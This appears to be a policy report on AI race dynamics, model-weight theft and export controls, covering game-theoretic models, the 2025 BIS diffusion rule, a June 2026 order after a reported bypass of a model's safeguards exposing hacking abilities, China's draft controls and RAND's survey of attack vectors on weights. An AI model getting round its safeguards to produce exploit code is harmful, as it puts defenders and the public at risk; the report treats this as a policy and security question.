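In the Armstrong model, a smaller lead never makes a race safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) gets a more mixed result by letting the race run over many periods. In each period, two states choose whether to deploy a technology now or wait until they understand it better. If they deploy, they can choose a more powerful version, which is more likely both to win and to cause a shared disaster, or a weaker version that they understand well. Knowledge grows partly by chance, so the state that starts behind may catch up.

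A laggard that is far behind waits because it has little chance of winning even if it cuts corners. One that is only moderately hostile also waits, because it doesn't mind losing enough to take the risk. If either catches up, the danger rises, as in the Armstrong model. A hostile laggard that is fairly close gambles, because it can win only by deploying something it doesn't yet understand. Stafford and colleagues compare it to a runner who is close enough to win by taking a shortcut but not by running. If this laggard catches up, it no longer needs to gamble, and the shared risk falls.

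The effect of a leak therefore depends on who receives it. Leaked weights would make the race more dangerous if they reached a competitor that is friendly or far behind, but might make it less dangerous if they reached a capable and frustrated one, at least until the leader's next model restored the gap. China has strong developers and limited access to advanced chips, and could plausibly be either kind of competitor. The draft gives no way to tell which, because nobody has measured the threshold between them.

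Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can increase the total risk, because states become willing to deploy more dangerous versions. Once the technology is fairly safe, further improvements reduce the total risk. This matters when stolen material includes safety methods, because a thief who gets a developer's safeguards along with the weights has a safer system but also more reason to use it early.

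Gan (2026) finds in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that complete openness could end the race. Gan models three AI labs that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of catastrophe. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts in every field. Racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three labs followed the same rule on how much computing power goes to research, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4%.

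If every lab instead published its findings immediately, the labs would slow to the same pace as under the common rule, without needing that rule. No lab could get ahead, so none would gain from racing. Each lab's research would also advance every other lab's models, so each lab would bear the full risk its own work creates, whereas a racing lab bears only part of it.

In the Armstrong model, a complete leak reduces both D and the leader's safety to zero, whereas in Gan's, complete and permanent sharing produces the greatest caution. The results differ because level teams in the Armstrong model can still win by cutting corners, and therefore do, while Gan's labs can't win that way because everyone immediately gets whatever they discover. A theft is much closer to the Armstrong case, since it happens once, helps one rival, and leaves the prize for the next advance in place. Gan adds that real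 publication also falls short of the ideal, since it comes with a delay, labs keep some research private, and foreign rivals read it too.

The 18 months and the 75% are inputs to Gan's model, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose how strongly labs respond to competition so that the racing labs would behave as the example assumes. These figures affect the size of the difference between 18 and 69 months, but not the result about openness.

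### Rivals who can watch each other and stop

Teams in the Armstrong model choose their safety level once, but real developers can slow down, see what a rival does and speed up again. Two papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh examine what this changes.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that develop a technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. The risk of disaster comes from the more advanced firm's progress, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. The paper assumes that a firm's proportional gain from its own progress does not shrink as its rival advances. For example, in a market where customers choose the better product, a firm that is far ahead already has most of the customers, so another advance wins it few more, whereas a firm level with its rival can win many.

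In one of the model's numerical examples, a firm whose rival is stuck at the starting point stops after about 1.9 units of time, while two firms that advance side by side stop after about 3.5. The example's risk formula implies a 44% chance of disaster in the first case and 78% in the second. The model contains no leaks, but a leak would move a firm from something like the first case towards the second. The example also suggests that a secure lead would only partly solve the problem, because even a firm without an active rival takes a very large risk for profit.

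Past a certain point in this model, each firm would rather stop if the other does too. If each can immediately see what the other does, both stop. When news of a stop travels slowly, there are outcomes in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain, because a firm that stops first loses ground before its rival notices. Both also race until disaster if each thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop. At intermediate levels of trust, speeding up the news can at first make things worse, since each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

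*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can pause and restart while safety research advances at a steady pace. There is no danger while the leading firm stays at or below the level safety research has reached. Three outcomes are possible, depending on how dangerous it is to run ahead of safety. In a numerical example, each firm's own progress raises its profit twice as fast as its rival's progress lowers it, and safety research moves at half of full speed. If the effective danger is below 0.5, the firms race. If it is above 1, unconditional racing no longer makes sense for them. Between these values, they may either race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other.

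When both firms hold back, a leader whose technology isn't too far ahead of safety research pauses until that research or its rival catches up. The two firms then advance together at the pace of safety research. A leak that helps the rival catch up sooner only shortens the wait. But if the leader expects its rival to race regardless, slowing down gives up the lead for no lasting gain. In one worked example, slowing down is worth 0.3396 to the leader and racing 0.3448. The technology and the risk are the same as when both firms hold back, so a small change in expectations can decide the outcome. A theft might well cause such a change, because it suggests that the rival is racing.

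Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm can hide its newest models until it deploys them. A longer delay lets the firm build a bigger lead before its rival responds, which makes it more tempting to break an understanding to hold back. Firms can tolerate more secrecy when racing is more dangerous. For the example above, if the danger is constant once a firm runs ahead of safety, the formulas give a longest tolerable delay of 0.09 units of time at a danger of 0.6 and 0.61 units at 0.9.

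Keeping a model's weights secret and hiding its capabilities would both count as good security, but in this formal model only hiding capabilities makes restraint harder. A developer could protect the weights and still let rivals or an inspector verify what its internal models can do. Such disclosure carries the risk Emery-Xu and colleagues describe, that rivals discover they are close and speed up. It looks more attractive if firms can respond to each other over time than if they make one irreversible choice.

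A leak also makes it riskier for a leader to pause on its own. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a front-runner and a laggard each choose between racing and a moratorium, and their odds of winning depend on the size of the lead. The paper assumes that a racing country sets safety at 0.85. With a lead of 0.2 and a technological uncertainty of 0.1, the paper's formulas give the front-runner an 88% chance of winning if both pause and a 62% chance if only the laggard races. A leak that cuts the lead to 0.05 lowers these chances to 62% and 27%, so a front-runner that pauses while the laggard races will probably lose.

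These models share some gaps. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a race between two powers, lists two that apply widely: real races may have many participants, and the model fixes the pace at which people learn to make AI safe, though that pace depends on how much each side invests. None of the models above includes a thief who decides whether to steal or a developer who decides how much to spend on security. Their results about leaks come from assuming a smaller gap between rivals.

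### Whether likely theft makes racing pointless

Leaks can change behaviour before they happen, because a country that expects rivals to steal whatever it builds has less to gain from building it first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use this point in *Against racing to AGI* as part of their case against racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work.

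Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the view, held by supporters of racing, that the first country to control AGI could dominate all the others. They argue that a country would probably need a large lead to do this, since a rival with slightly weaker AI could still defend itself, and that a large lead is hard to keep. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, they doubt that AI companies can soon stop a capable state from stealing a model. A rival with the skill to run and improve stolen weights could therefore keep catching up, and it could also sabotage or attack the leader's data centres.

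The paper presents the choice as a table of payoffs. The version below gives one country's payoffs, first as supporters of racing see them and then after the paper's corrections.

| | The rival doesn't race | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The country doesn't race | 3 | 0 |
| The country races | 4, corrected to 3 | 2, corrected to 1 |

The original payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff from mutual racing to 1 because of the added danger of catastrophe, and the payoff from racing alone to 3 because theft and sabotage make domination less likely. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

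The corrected table supports a weaker claim. Racing is now no better than restraint if the rival holds back, but it is still better if the rival races, so a country that sees any chance of its rival racing would still choose to race. Theft alone therefore doesn't establish Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's conclusion. They separately argue that racing makes the rival more likely to race, and that deterrence and agreements can make that less likely. They also warn against reading much into the numbers beyond their order.

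The argument about theft could be stronger. If stealing from the winner keeps the loser close behind, losing should also hurt less, but the table leaves the loser's payoff at 0. If it were above 1, a country would do better to hold back even against a rival that races, because it could let the rival take the risks and then copy the result. That payoff depends on how good and how timely the copy would be, and the thief would still suffer in any catastrophe the winner caused.

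Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't consider their points conclusive, because developers might use AI to improve their security until theft stops working. Very fast progress might also open a large gap before anyone could steal anything, although they expect such speed would make it harder for any country to stay in control of its systems.

On this view, a government that makes theft impossible also makes winning more valuable, which gives it and its rivals more reason to race. In the Armstrong model, by contrast, a secure lead lets the leader be careful. Both can be right, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask whether a country should start racing, while Armstrong and colleagues ask how a team behaves once the race is under way. Governments deciding on export controls in 2026 are closer to the second situation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025 that no AGI race had yet begun,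 but in September 2026 the heads of several leading American AI companies were publicly calling for ways to slow one down.

### Theft in simulation games

In a game, players choose whether to steal, and the victims choose how to react. Between September 2020 and July 2024, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI, for a total of almost 200 hours of play. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports on these sessions.

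Four teams play the US government, the Chinese government and two technology companies. In each turn, every team takes up to two policy actions that it devises itself and decides which AI research to fund, and it may keep its choices secret. The teams have scores for political influence, military strength, cyber power and budget. A facilitator settles the results, often by rolling dice. The race ends when a team builds what the designers call radically transformative AI, which changes society as profoundly as farming or the steam engine did. Another roll then determines whether that AI is safe.

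Most sessions had 8 to 12 players, from universities, think tanks, training courses, student groups, AI companies and insurers. Five sessions, with 20 to 60 people each, took place at conferences of the effective altruism community, which takes a strong interest in AI risk. At least 39 of the 43 sessions included someone with expert knowledge. In at least ten, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance.

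Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the theft of weights or algorithmic secrets "one of the most common things seen in all games", but don't give a count. The thefts were often secret, and players who had led throughout often found out near the end that they had lost their advantage. Late in the game, one side often led in AI research and the other in cyber power, and the side that was behind in research stole what it lacked. Attacks sometimes succeeded even when a government and its companies had combined their cyber defences.

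The consequences of theft varied. A theft in the final turn could let both sides finish together, and each then rolled separately for safety, so there were two chances of a dangerous system. Some thefts led to cyberattacks or military action, others led to negotiations, and sometimes nobody reacted. Gruetzemacher and colleagues consider the loss of key secrets one of the most likely triggers for a war late in an AI race. But in quite a few games, the team that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. In those games, a theft might have prevented the attack by giving that team another way to catch up.

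The games show that informed people, when given the role of a government that is falling behind, readily think of stealing the leader's model. They don't show how often real developers will lose their weights. The designers made cyber power one of the game's main resources and let players hide their actions, which encourages theft. The same three people designed the game, decided whether players' actions succeeded and later reported what they remembered. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions.

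A written scenario is weaker evidence than a game, because its writers choose everyone's moves. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in 2025. In the story, China steals the weights of Agent-2, an American model that speeds up AI research. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites this theft to illustrate how a leak sets off a sprint to copy and scale up the stolen system, with no time to develop new safeguards.

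The scenario is useful for planning because it makes the steps between a theft and a faster race concrete enough to criticise. But it isn't evidence that a theft would speed up the race, since the writers decided that it would. Gan's model isn't independent support either, because its racing speed and risk of catastrophe come from the same group.

### Whether a leader would spend a secure lead on safety

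The claim that leaks make races more dangerous assumes that the leader would otherwise use its lead to be careful. In the Armstrong model, the leader does so automatically, because it has no other use for a lead larger than it needs to win. A real company can use a lead to take more customers, raise money or start on its next AI model.

The games offer some evidence against the assumption. No team that reached radically transformative AI delayed deploying it over safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered the choice in almost every session. Many of these players knew a lot about AI risk and had warned others about it throughout the game. But several teams often finished in the same turn, so few had a lead secure enough to allow a delay. The game was also about to end, and a disaster had no consequences for the players. In some games, players paused at an earlier stage, which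 often led to a better result, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues suspect that such caution is less realistic.

A small-stakes experiment gives some support to the other side. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. The unsafe option brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but built up a risk of up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The researchers attribute unsafe choices to early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind, as well as appetite for risk. If that holds for companies, protecting a lead would remove one motive for unsafe development. However, the risk in the experiment fell only on the person who took it, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone.

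Heads of AI companies have also expressed support for slowing down, but together with their competitors. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In September 2026, Amodei called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support. Such statements are easy to make, and none of the four promised to use his own company's lead to slow down alone.

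A leader's caution therefore probably depends on all its close competitors, while better security and export controls affect only some of them. They can keep a Chinese developer from catching up through theft, but they do nothing about an American competitor that is a few months behind and building its own models. Gan finds that when a single lab slows to the pace that would be best for all of them, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the risk reduction that a common rule would bring. If the American developers race each other, a secure lead over China would mostly give them more room to do so. The lead would improve safety more if they also had to follow a shared speed limit, because fear of a foreign rival would then be their main remaining reason to break it.

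## Controls tried since 2025 and the security they assumed

Officials who write an export control on AI software have to decide which leaks it should guard against and who is responsible for preventing them. The United States has tried two such controls since January 2025, and China published a draft of its own in October 2026. The US rule of January 2025 depended on well-guarded buildings and networks, while the June 2026 order depended on a developer's safeguards and on knowing who its users were.

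### The January 2025 rule

In the last week of the Biden administration, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List to cover the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more computational operations. BIS used operations as a rough measure of ability because models trained with more computing power generally perform better. Developers also set a computing budget before training, so they would know in advance whether the rule applied. BIS said it would consider better measures if any became available.

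The rule would have required a licence to send these weights abroad. An exception covered companies headquartered in the United States or in 18 other places that BIS trusted, including Britain, Canada, Japan and Taiwan. These companies could have received weights without a licence and kept them in most other countries, but not in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS would normally have refused applications from everyone else. The rule also covered models trained abroad on chips subject to US export law.

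BIS said it was this strict because files spread easily, and even one leak could permanently give a terrorist organisation the model's full abilities. It recognised that weights could be stolen even from an approved company in an allied country with good export controls, so it wanted to check that each recipient had adequate security before any weights moved.

The rule put no new limits on hosted models, such as chatbots and APIs, so a hospital in India could use a model over the internet even though BIS would probably have refused it the weights. BIS noted that developers build in safeguards that help stop these services from assisting with weapons or cyberattacks. This approach assumed that the safeguards would work as long as developers kept control of the weights, an assumption that failed in June 2026.

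The rule's chip controls were also meant to preserve a lead. BIS capped the computing power that approved companies from less trusted countries could install, to keep them about 12 months behind the clusters needed for the most advanced models. Two leaks a year, the higher rate in the earlier calculation, would have removed more than half of that lead.

### Guards, dedicated machines and a speed limit

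To use the exception, an exporter had to make sure the recipient met three groups of security conditions. The first group covered the building and its general defences. The data centre had to meet the standard that the US government sets for cloud services handling its most sensitive unclassified data, plus nine other controls. An accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. The server area could not have windows, and the site needed either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time.

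The second group dealt with the weights. They had to be on dedicated machines that held no other organisation's data. For every connection that gave direct or indirect access to the weights, the operator had to work out the data rate its legitimate use required, then monitor the traffic and cap it at that rate. If that rate would let someone extract the weights within six months, the connection could offer only a narrow, well-defined API, which the operator had to review and secure against extraction.

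A cap like this can slow down a thief who is already inside the network. At about 127 kilobytes a second, copying the two-terabyte model from the earlier example would take six months instead of a few hours. The developer would have far longer to notice the theft, and might have a better model by the time the copy finished. A popular chatbot sends its users text faster than the cap allows, so its connection would have needed the narrow API. The cap would not have stopped someone from walking out with a disk, which is one reason the rule also covered buildings and staff.

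The third group concerned people. The operator had to vet everyone with unescorted access to the data centre and exclude anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an embargoed country. People who had worked for companies from those countries needed extra vetting. The operator also had to run a programme to detect insider threats. These checks would catch a suspicious employment record but would be much less likely to catch someone a foreign service recruited after the vetting.

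The conditions were detailed, and assessors could have checked most of them. These measures would probably have stopped many criminals and made careless handling less likely. But a standard for unclassified data is a modest defence against a top intelligence service, and Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that AI companies can keep such a service out at all. BIS did not say which attackers it expected the measures to stop.

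### What the rule left unguarded

The rule's largest gap was in domestic security, which is awkward to regulate through export controls. Its conditions applied to weights that a company sent abroad, so a developer that kept its weights on a server in California had no security standard to meet under the rule, even though a foreign intelligence service would be most likely to look there. BIS's argument about stolen weights applies equally to an American data centre, since a thief can send a copy from there to anywhere in the world.

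The rule also exempted permanent, regular employees of companies headquartered in the United States or the trusted countries from the deemed-export requirement. A Chinese engineer at an American developer could work with the weights without a licence, while a former employee of a Chinese company needed additional vetting to enter a data centre abroad unescorted. The exemption avoided the loss of foreign researchers that Hendrycks and colleagues warn about, but it left developers' own security teams to prevent insider theft.

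The timing left a smaller gap, because companies would have had to comply with the licence requirement from 15 May 2025 but with the three groups of security conditions only from 15 January 2026. Operators needed time to refit buildings and bring in assessors, but the exception would have been available for eight months before the conditions that justified it took effect.

### Why BIS exempted published weights

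The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave several reasons for not controlling open-weight models. It knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open-weight models less capable than the best closed ones. It also saw benefits in publishing model weights. Small research groups could study safety and defences against cyberattacks, small companies could build products such as translation software, and governments could examine the models for themselves. BIS decided that these benefits outweighed the risks "for now", and said that the government would keep watching.

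BIS also exempted closed models that were less capable than the best published one, because there is little reason to steal a model when a better one is free. The exemption was a sensible answer to the foreign availability objection, but it let any company in the world narrow the American control by publishing a stronger model, and by 2026 that company could easily have been Chinese.

The 2025 test compared models on an aggregate of widely used benchmarks, which can hide large differences on particular tasks, such as the gap in browser attacks between Kimi K3 and the best closed models. A closed model that was unremarkable on average might therefore have escaped control, even if it was much better than any published model at the task a government most wants to restrict.

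The exemption also covered published models that someone had trained further, as long as the extra training took no more than 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the amount at which the control started. In some cases the limit was higher. Adapting a model for a single purpose usually takes far less, so a company could have considerably improved a published model at some task, kept the new version private and exported it without a licence.

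Under the exemption, a developer in the United States needed guards, dedicated machines and annual assessments to store its weights abroad for its own use, but it could publish the same weights without any of these because the security conditions expressly did not apply to intentional publication. Few developers would give away their best model just to avoid the security requirements.

### The rule's withdrawal

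In May 2025, days before the compliance deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The Commerce Department said the rule would have burdened American companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. Poland and Portugal, for example, were not among the 18 trusted places, although both belong to NATO. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), BIS told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule and promised a replacement.

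These objections were mostly about chips and diplomacy. The government did not call the security conditions too weak or too strict. It never enforced the rule, so there is no record of how operators would have met those conditions, and it is still unknown whether exported weights would have been safe under them. Commerce next acted against the spread of a model in June 2026, when it wrote to a single company.

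### Eighteen days in June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary process for AI developers to work with the government on the release of advanced models. A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model, according to its launch announcement. Three days later, Commerce placed Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 under export control.

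Researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards. Mayer Brown, citing public reports, writes that a US company told senior officials about it. The method reportedly gave users the models' unrestricted hacking abilities, including finding previously unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Cybersecurity News (2026) attributes the concerns to Amazon executives and reviewers at the National Security Agency.

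The order came as an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that BIS can send to one company. From 12 June, Anthropic needed a licence to export either model or make it available to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreign users at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

On 26 June, the government relaxed the order for Mythos 5 only. A second letter let Anthropic provide that model to certain trusted partners, including their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign staff use it again. Anthropic described the partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not mention exemptions for Fable 5.

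Another developer announced new models on the same day. At the government's request, it first released them only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials, and it called this a short-term step. The government got much the same restriction as it had from its letter to Anthropic, without having to defend a new theory of export law, although a request works only as long as the company agrees.

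On 30 June, after Anthropic had agreed to additional safeguards, Commerce told the company that neither model needed a licence any longer for exports or deemed exports. The sequence resembles a product recall, in which someone reports a defect, the maker withdraws the product, and sales resume after a repair.

### A control that depended on safeguards and identity

None of the reported reasons for the order involved stolen weights. The shutdown kept people from sending requests to the models, but the weights stayed on Anthropic's servers, where a thief could have reached them as easily as before. The order briefly reduced the risk from insiders by barring foreign staff, but that restriction was one of the first the government lifted.

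If Commerce had kept the order in force, Anthropic would have needed a reliable way to check nationality. An online account usually comes with an email address, a payment card and an internet address, none of which shows citizenship. Those details can make a French engineer in Texas look like a local customer or an American on holiday in Paris look foreign. Business accounts are harder to check because one account may carry requests from thousands of employees or from the users of another company's app. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Greenberg Traurig advised both developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls on users' nationality.

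Even good identity checks would be weak against a persistent adversary. Suppose a check stops 99 of every 100 false applications, and that attempts succeed or fail independently. An intelligence service that applies under different names has a 63% chance of getting at least one account after 100 attempts, and a 95% chance after 300. Real attempts aren't independent, since an investigator who finds one false account may find others like it. But an adversary can also pay a genuine American customer to share an account, or trick them into it, and a passport check would not catch that. Unauthorised users had already gained access to an earlier model, Mythos Preview, in April 2026.

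This makes safeguards the more important of the two defences. If a hosted model reliably refuses to write working attack code, it matters much less that a spy has an account. If the safeguards fail, the developer has to keep out every hostile user, including Americans, whom a rule about foreign persons does not cover. An order based on nationality therefore suited the reported problem badly, because a jailbreak works the same way for users of any nationality.

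The government seems to have moved in this direction. Its letter of 26 June relied on vetting organisations and exempted their foreign employees, so nobody had to establish each user's nationality. A power company can check its own staff and limit who uses the model, and Anthropic can hold one customer responsible. Vetting organisations is much easier than checking the general public, but it works only while the model has few customers.

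### Whether access is an export

The order also raised the question of whether Commerce had the power to issue it, since it contradicted BIS's long-standing advice on hosted software. Mayer Brown counts three BIS opinions that gave this advice, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, all still on the BIS website in June 2026. The 2025 rule had also left API access unrestricted.

Commerce relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The regulations also let BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown finds public evidence for that risk in reports of the models' hacking abilities. But it knows of no precedent for using a provision about particular countries to require a licence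 for every foreign person.

Another difficulty is that the regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item. The blueprint for a missile engine is technology because someone needs it to build the engine. The letter treated the models as controlled technology without identifying what other item they were needed for. Commerce might answer that attack code is software, and that a model able to write it is information for developing that software. But the customer receives only the model's output, not the model itself.

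Mayer Brown describes a narrower reading, in which BIS wanted to control the dangerous output and was making no claim about AI models in general. That reading would fit the facts better, since officials feared that working attack code would reach foreign intelligence services. It would also make the control depend entirely on safeguards. A developer could comply by preventing its model from producing such code for anyone.

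The Remote Access Security Act, a bill still pending in Congress at the end of June 2026, would amend the 2018 law to let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown takes the bill's existence as a sign that BIS needs new authority to do this. The three opinions are stronger evidence that BIS lacked the power, because legislators sometimes propose a law just to remove doubt about a power an agency already has. The act would settle the legal dispute, but it would not make it easier to find out who is behind an account.

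Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, asked a judge to strike down the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's legal authority. The withdrawal on 30 June probably removed most of what the company was suing about. Commerce gave up the licence requirement but did not have to concede in its letter that the requirement had been unlawful, so the department could try the same legal theory again.

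Whether access counts as an export also determines which kind of security matters. If it does not, a software export control covers the weights and the people who handle them, and it works as long as nobody steals the weights. If it does, every request from a foreign user needs permission, and a developer has to protect its accounts as carefully as its weights because each borrowed password may lead to a violation.

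### What the order cost allies

Canada was one of the 18 trusted places in the 2025 rule, but the June order treated a Canadian like any other foreign person. The table compares the two measures, and its 2025 column shows what BIS would have allowed if it had enforced the rule.

| Situation | January 2025 rule | Order of 12 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A Canadian company stores the weights on its own secured servers | No licence needed | Licence needed |
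| An engineer in Canada sends a request to the hosted model | No licence needed | Licence needed |
| A permanent employee of the US developer, who is a foreign national, works with the weights | No licence needed | Licence needed |
| An Indian company asks for a copy of the weights | Licence needed, normally refused | Licence needed |

The 2025 rule would have let a Canadian bank keep the whole model in its own data centre if the bank met the security conditions, but the order stopped its engineers from even querying the model. This mattered because a model that finds software flaws is as useful to defenders as to attackers. The government began restoring access on 26 June, starting with organisations in the United States. Allied power grids and banks, which often run the same software as American ones, had to wait.

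An essay in Lawfare argues that such measures rest on a mistaken belief that the United States can capture most of AI's economic benefits by keeping its best models for itself. The June order is weak evidence about that belief because it lasted only 18 days and followed a security scare. A longer shutdown would be a better test. Foreign companies that build their products on an American model now know that a letter can switch it off overnight, so they have reason to keep a Chinese or European alternative ready, even if it is somewhat worse.

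### China's draft of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to their catalogue of those that companies may not export or may export only with permission. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) counts 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. The draft would prohibit exports of 14 and restrict exports of the other 26.

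China's draft controls would ban exports of the core technology behind large models trained on sensitive national data, and behind AI agents that serve national defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) reports that the draft also covers chip design and large computing clusters. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) adds that it would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws. These same abilities had alarmed American officials in June.

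Chinese media explain the draft in two ways. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes it as routine management not aimed at any particular country. The state-run Global Times quotes analysts who consider it necessary for national security because China now exports advanced technology as well as importing it. The two accounts are compatible, since China updates the catalogue from time to time and now has AI technology it does not want to lose.

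China's draft controls treat offering a service differently from handing over technology. According to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026), some digital services would fall outside the rules on exporting large models. This is close to the position the United States took in January 2025 and abandoned in June 2026. Chinese companies could keep selling access abroad without having to check every user's nationality. Like the 2025 rule, this approach would work only if the technology behind the service stays secure.

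Since 16 October, before the catalogue was final, the ministries have required companies to register certain transfers in advance. Officials learn about the exports that companies report, but registration does nothing about hidden exports or theft. The ban on exporting models trained on sensitive national data may be easier to enforce, because the Chinese state probably guards many of those models already and few of their owners would want to sell them.

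Open-weight models are a harder problem for China than for the United States, because Chinese companies publish so many of their best ones. The weights of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 became available for download around the time of the draft. If the final rules treat publication as an export, Chinese developers will have to seek permission to publish weights, a practice that has won them users all over the world. If the rules exempt publication, a company could need permission to sell a model to one foreign customer but not to publish its weights for anyone to download.

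DIGITIMES reports that the draft targets top-ranked models. If officials rely on public rankings, they may not learn that a model is good enough to restrict until after its release, which would be too late for an open-weight model. A computing threshold like the one in the American rule measures ability more crudely, but a developer can apply it before training begins.

A strict Chinese rule would make American controls more effective, because the next company to publish a comparable model is likely to be Chinese. If Chinese restrictions lengthened the wait for a published equivalent from four months to a year, an American control would keep its model from terrorist groups and from countries without leading developers for longer. By the earlier calculation, the gain would be about seven and a half months at 0.1 leaks a year, but only a little over two months at 2 leaks a year. American developers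 with good security would therefore benefit most from the Chinese rule.

### What a control can still do after publication

Once a model is published, a control can act only at the chokepoints Khawam points to, where people who want to use the model need something a government can withhold. Computing power is the obvious candidate, since anyone who wants to run a large model at scale or train it much further has to buy or rent advanced chips.

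Companies that received chips under the 2025 rule's exception had to promise not to rent them to customers based outside the trusted countries for training the most advanced models. If a customer with a foreign parent company trained a model above the threshold, BIS also expected the American cloud provider to ask whether the customer planned to send the weights abroad. The provider could be held partly responsible for an illegal export. A government could adapt these duties to published models by requiring cloud providers to ask who is running or retraining them, and for what purpose.

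As with stolen weights, a shortage of chips would mainly hold back large projects and would do little to stop a criminal who needs one attack program. The decision to publish is the last point at which that kind of misuse can be effectively limited.

An essay in Just Security opposes export controls on open models. To comply, a developer would have to check the identity of everyone who downloads the model, which would mean the model was no longer open. The essay argues that this would hurt American innovation and leadership in open models without stopping foreign misuse, and points out that export controls do little about misuse at home. It argues for judging models one by one instead. This approach would fit the evidence on hacking abilities, which shows that a model can be harmless in most respects and dangerous in one. But someone would have to test each model before its weights go online.

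A rule on publication would also face a free-speech challenge in the United States. In *Junger v. Daley*, a case about encryption exports, a federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A developer could argue that publishing weights is speech too, and that a licence requirement lets officials censor it in advance. The government could reply that nobody reads weights to learn ideas. The same court said judges should consider what code does when they weigh the government's interest in regulating it, and an advanced model can do far more than an encryption program.

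The objection is much weaker against a control on closed weights, since a company that keeps a file secret isn't trying to tell the public anything. American law therefore makes it easiest to restrict the models that developers already want to protect, and those restrictions are only as effective as the developers' security.

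## How hard frontier models are to steal: security assessments and attack tests

How hard a model is to steal depends on who is trying to steal it. Little public evidence shows how well a leading developer's defences would hold up against an intelligence service. Most of what outsiders know comes from security experts, who have listed possible attack routes and estimated which attackers could use them. In 2026, researchers tested how well AI models can attack networks by themselves, and the results suggest that some older estimates are already too optimistic.

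### RAND's survey of the ways in

Much of the later work builds on RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including six government security officials, eight senior security staff at leading AI companies and two specialists in insider threats. They also reviewed academic papers, government documents and reports of past break-ins.

RAND found 38 attack vectors, or ways for a thief to get closer to the weights, and sorted them into nine categories. Four are ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, using other people's credentials, defeating the system that controls access, and going around it. The other five are attacks specific to AI systems, eavesdropping, physical intrusion, compromised suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired. RAND looked for a real attack that had used each vector. If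 it found none, it kept the vector only if most of the experts who commented thought it was likely to emerge, or if several vouched for cases that aren't public.

The experts then scored each vector from 1 to 5 on how likely a single operation using it was to succeed, for each of five classes of attacker. RAND took a rough middle of their opinions after several rounds of comments and some workshops. Eight of the vectors are probably out of reach for criminals and insiders but feasible for states, so a company that plans only for criminals could easily miss them.

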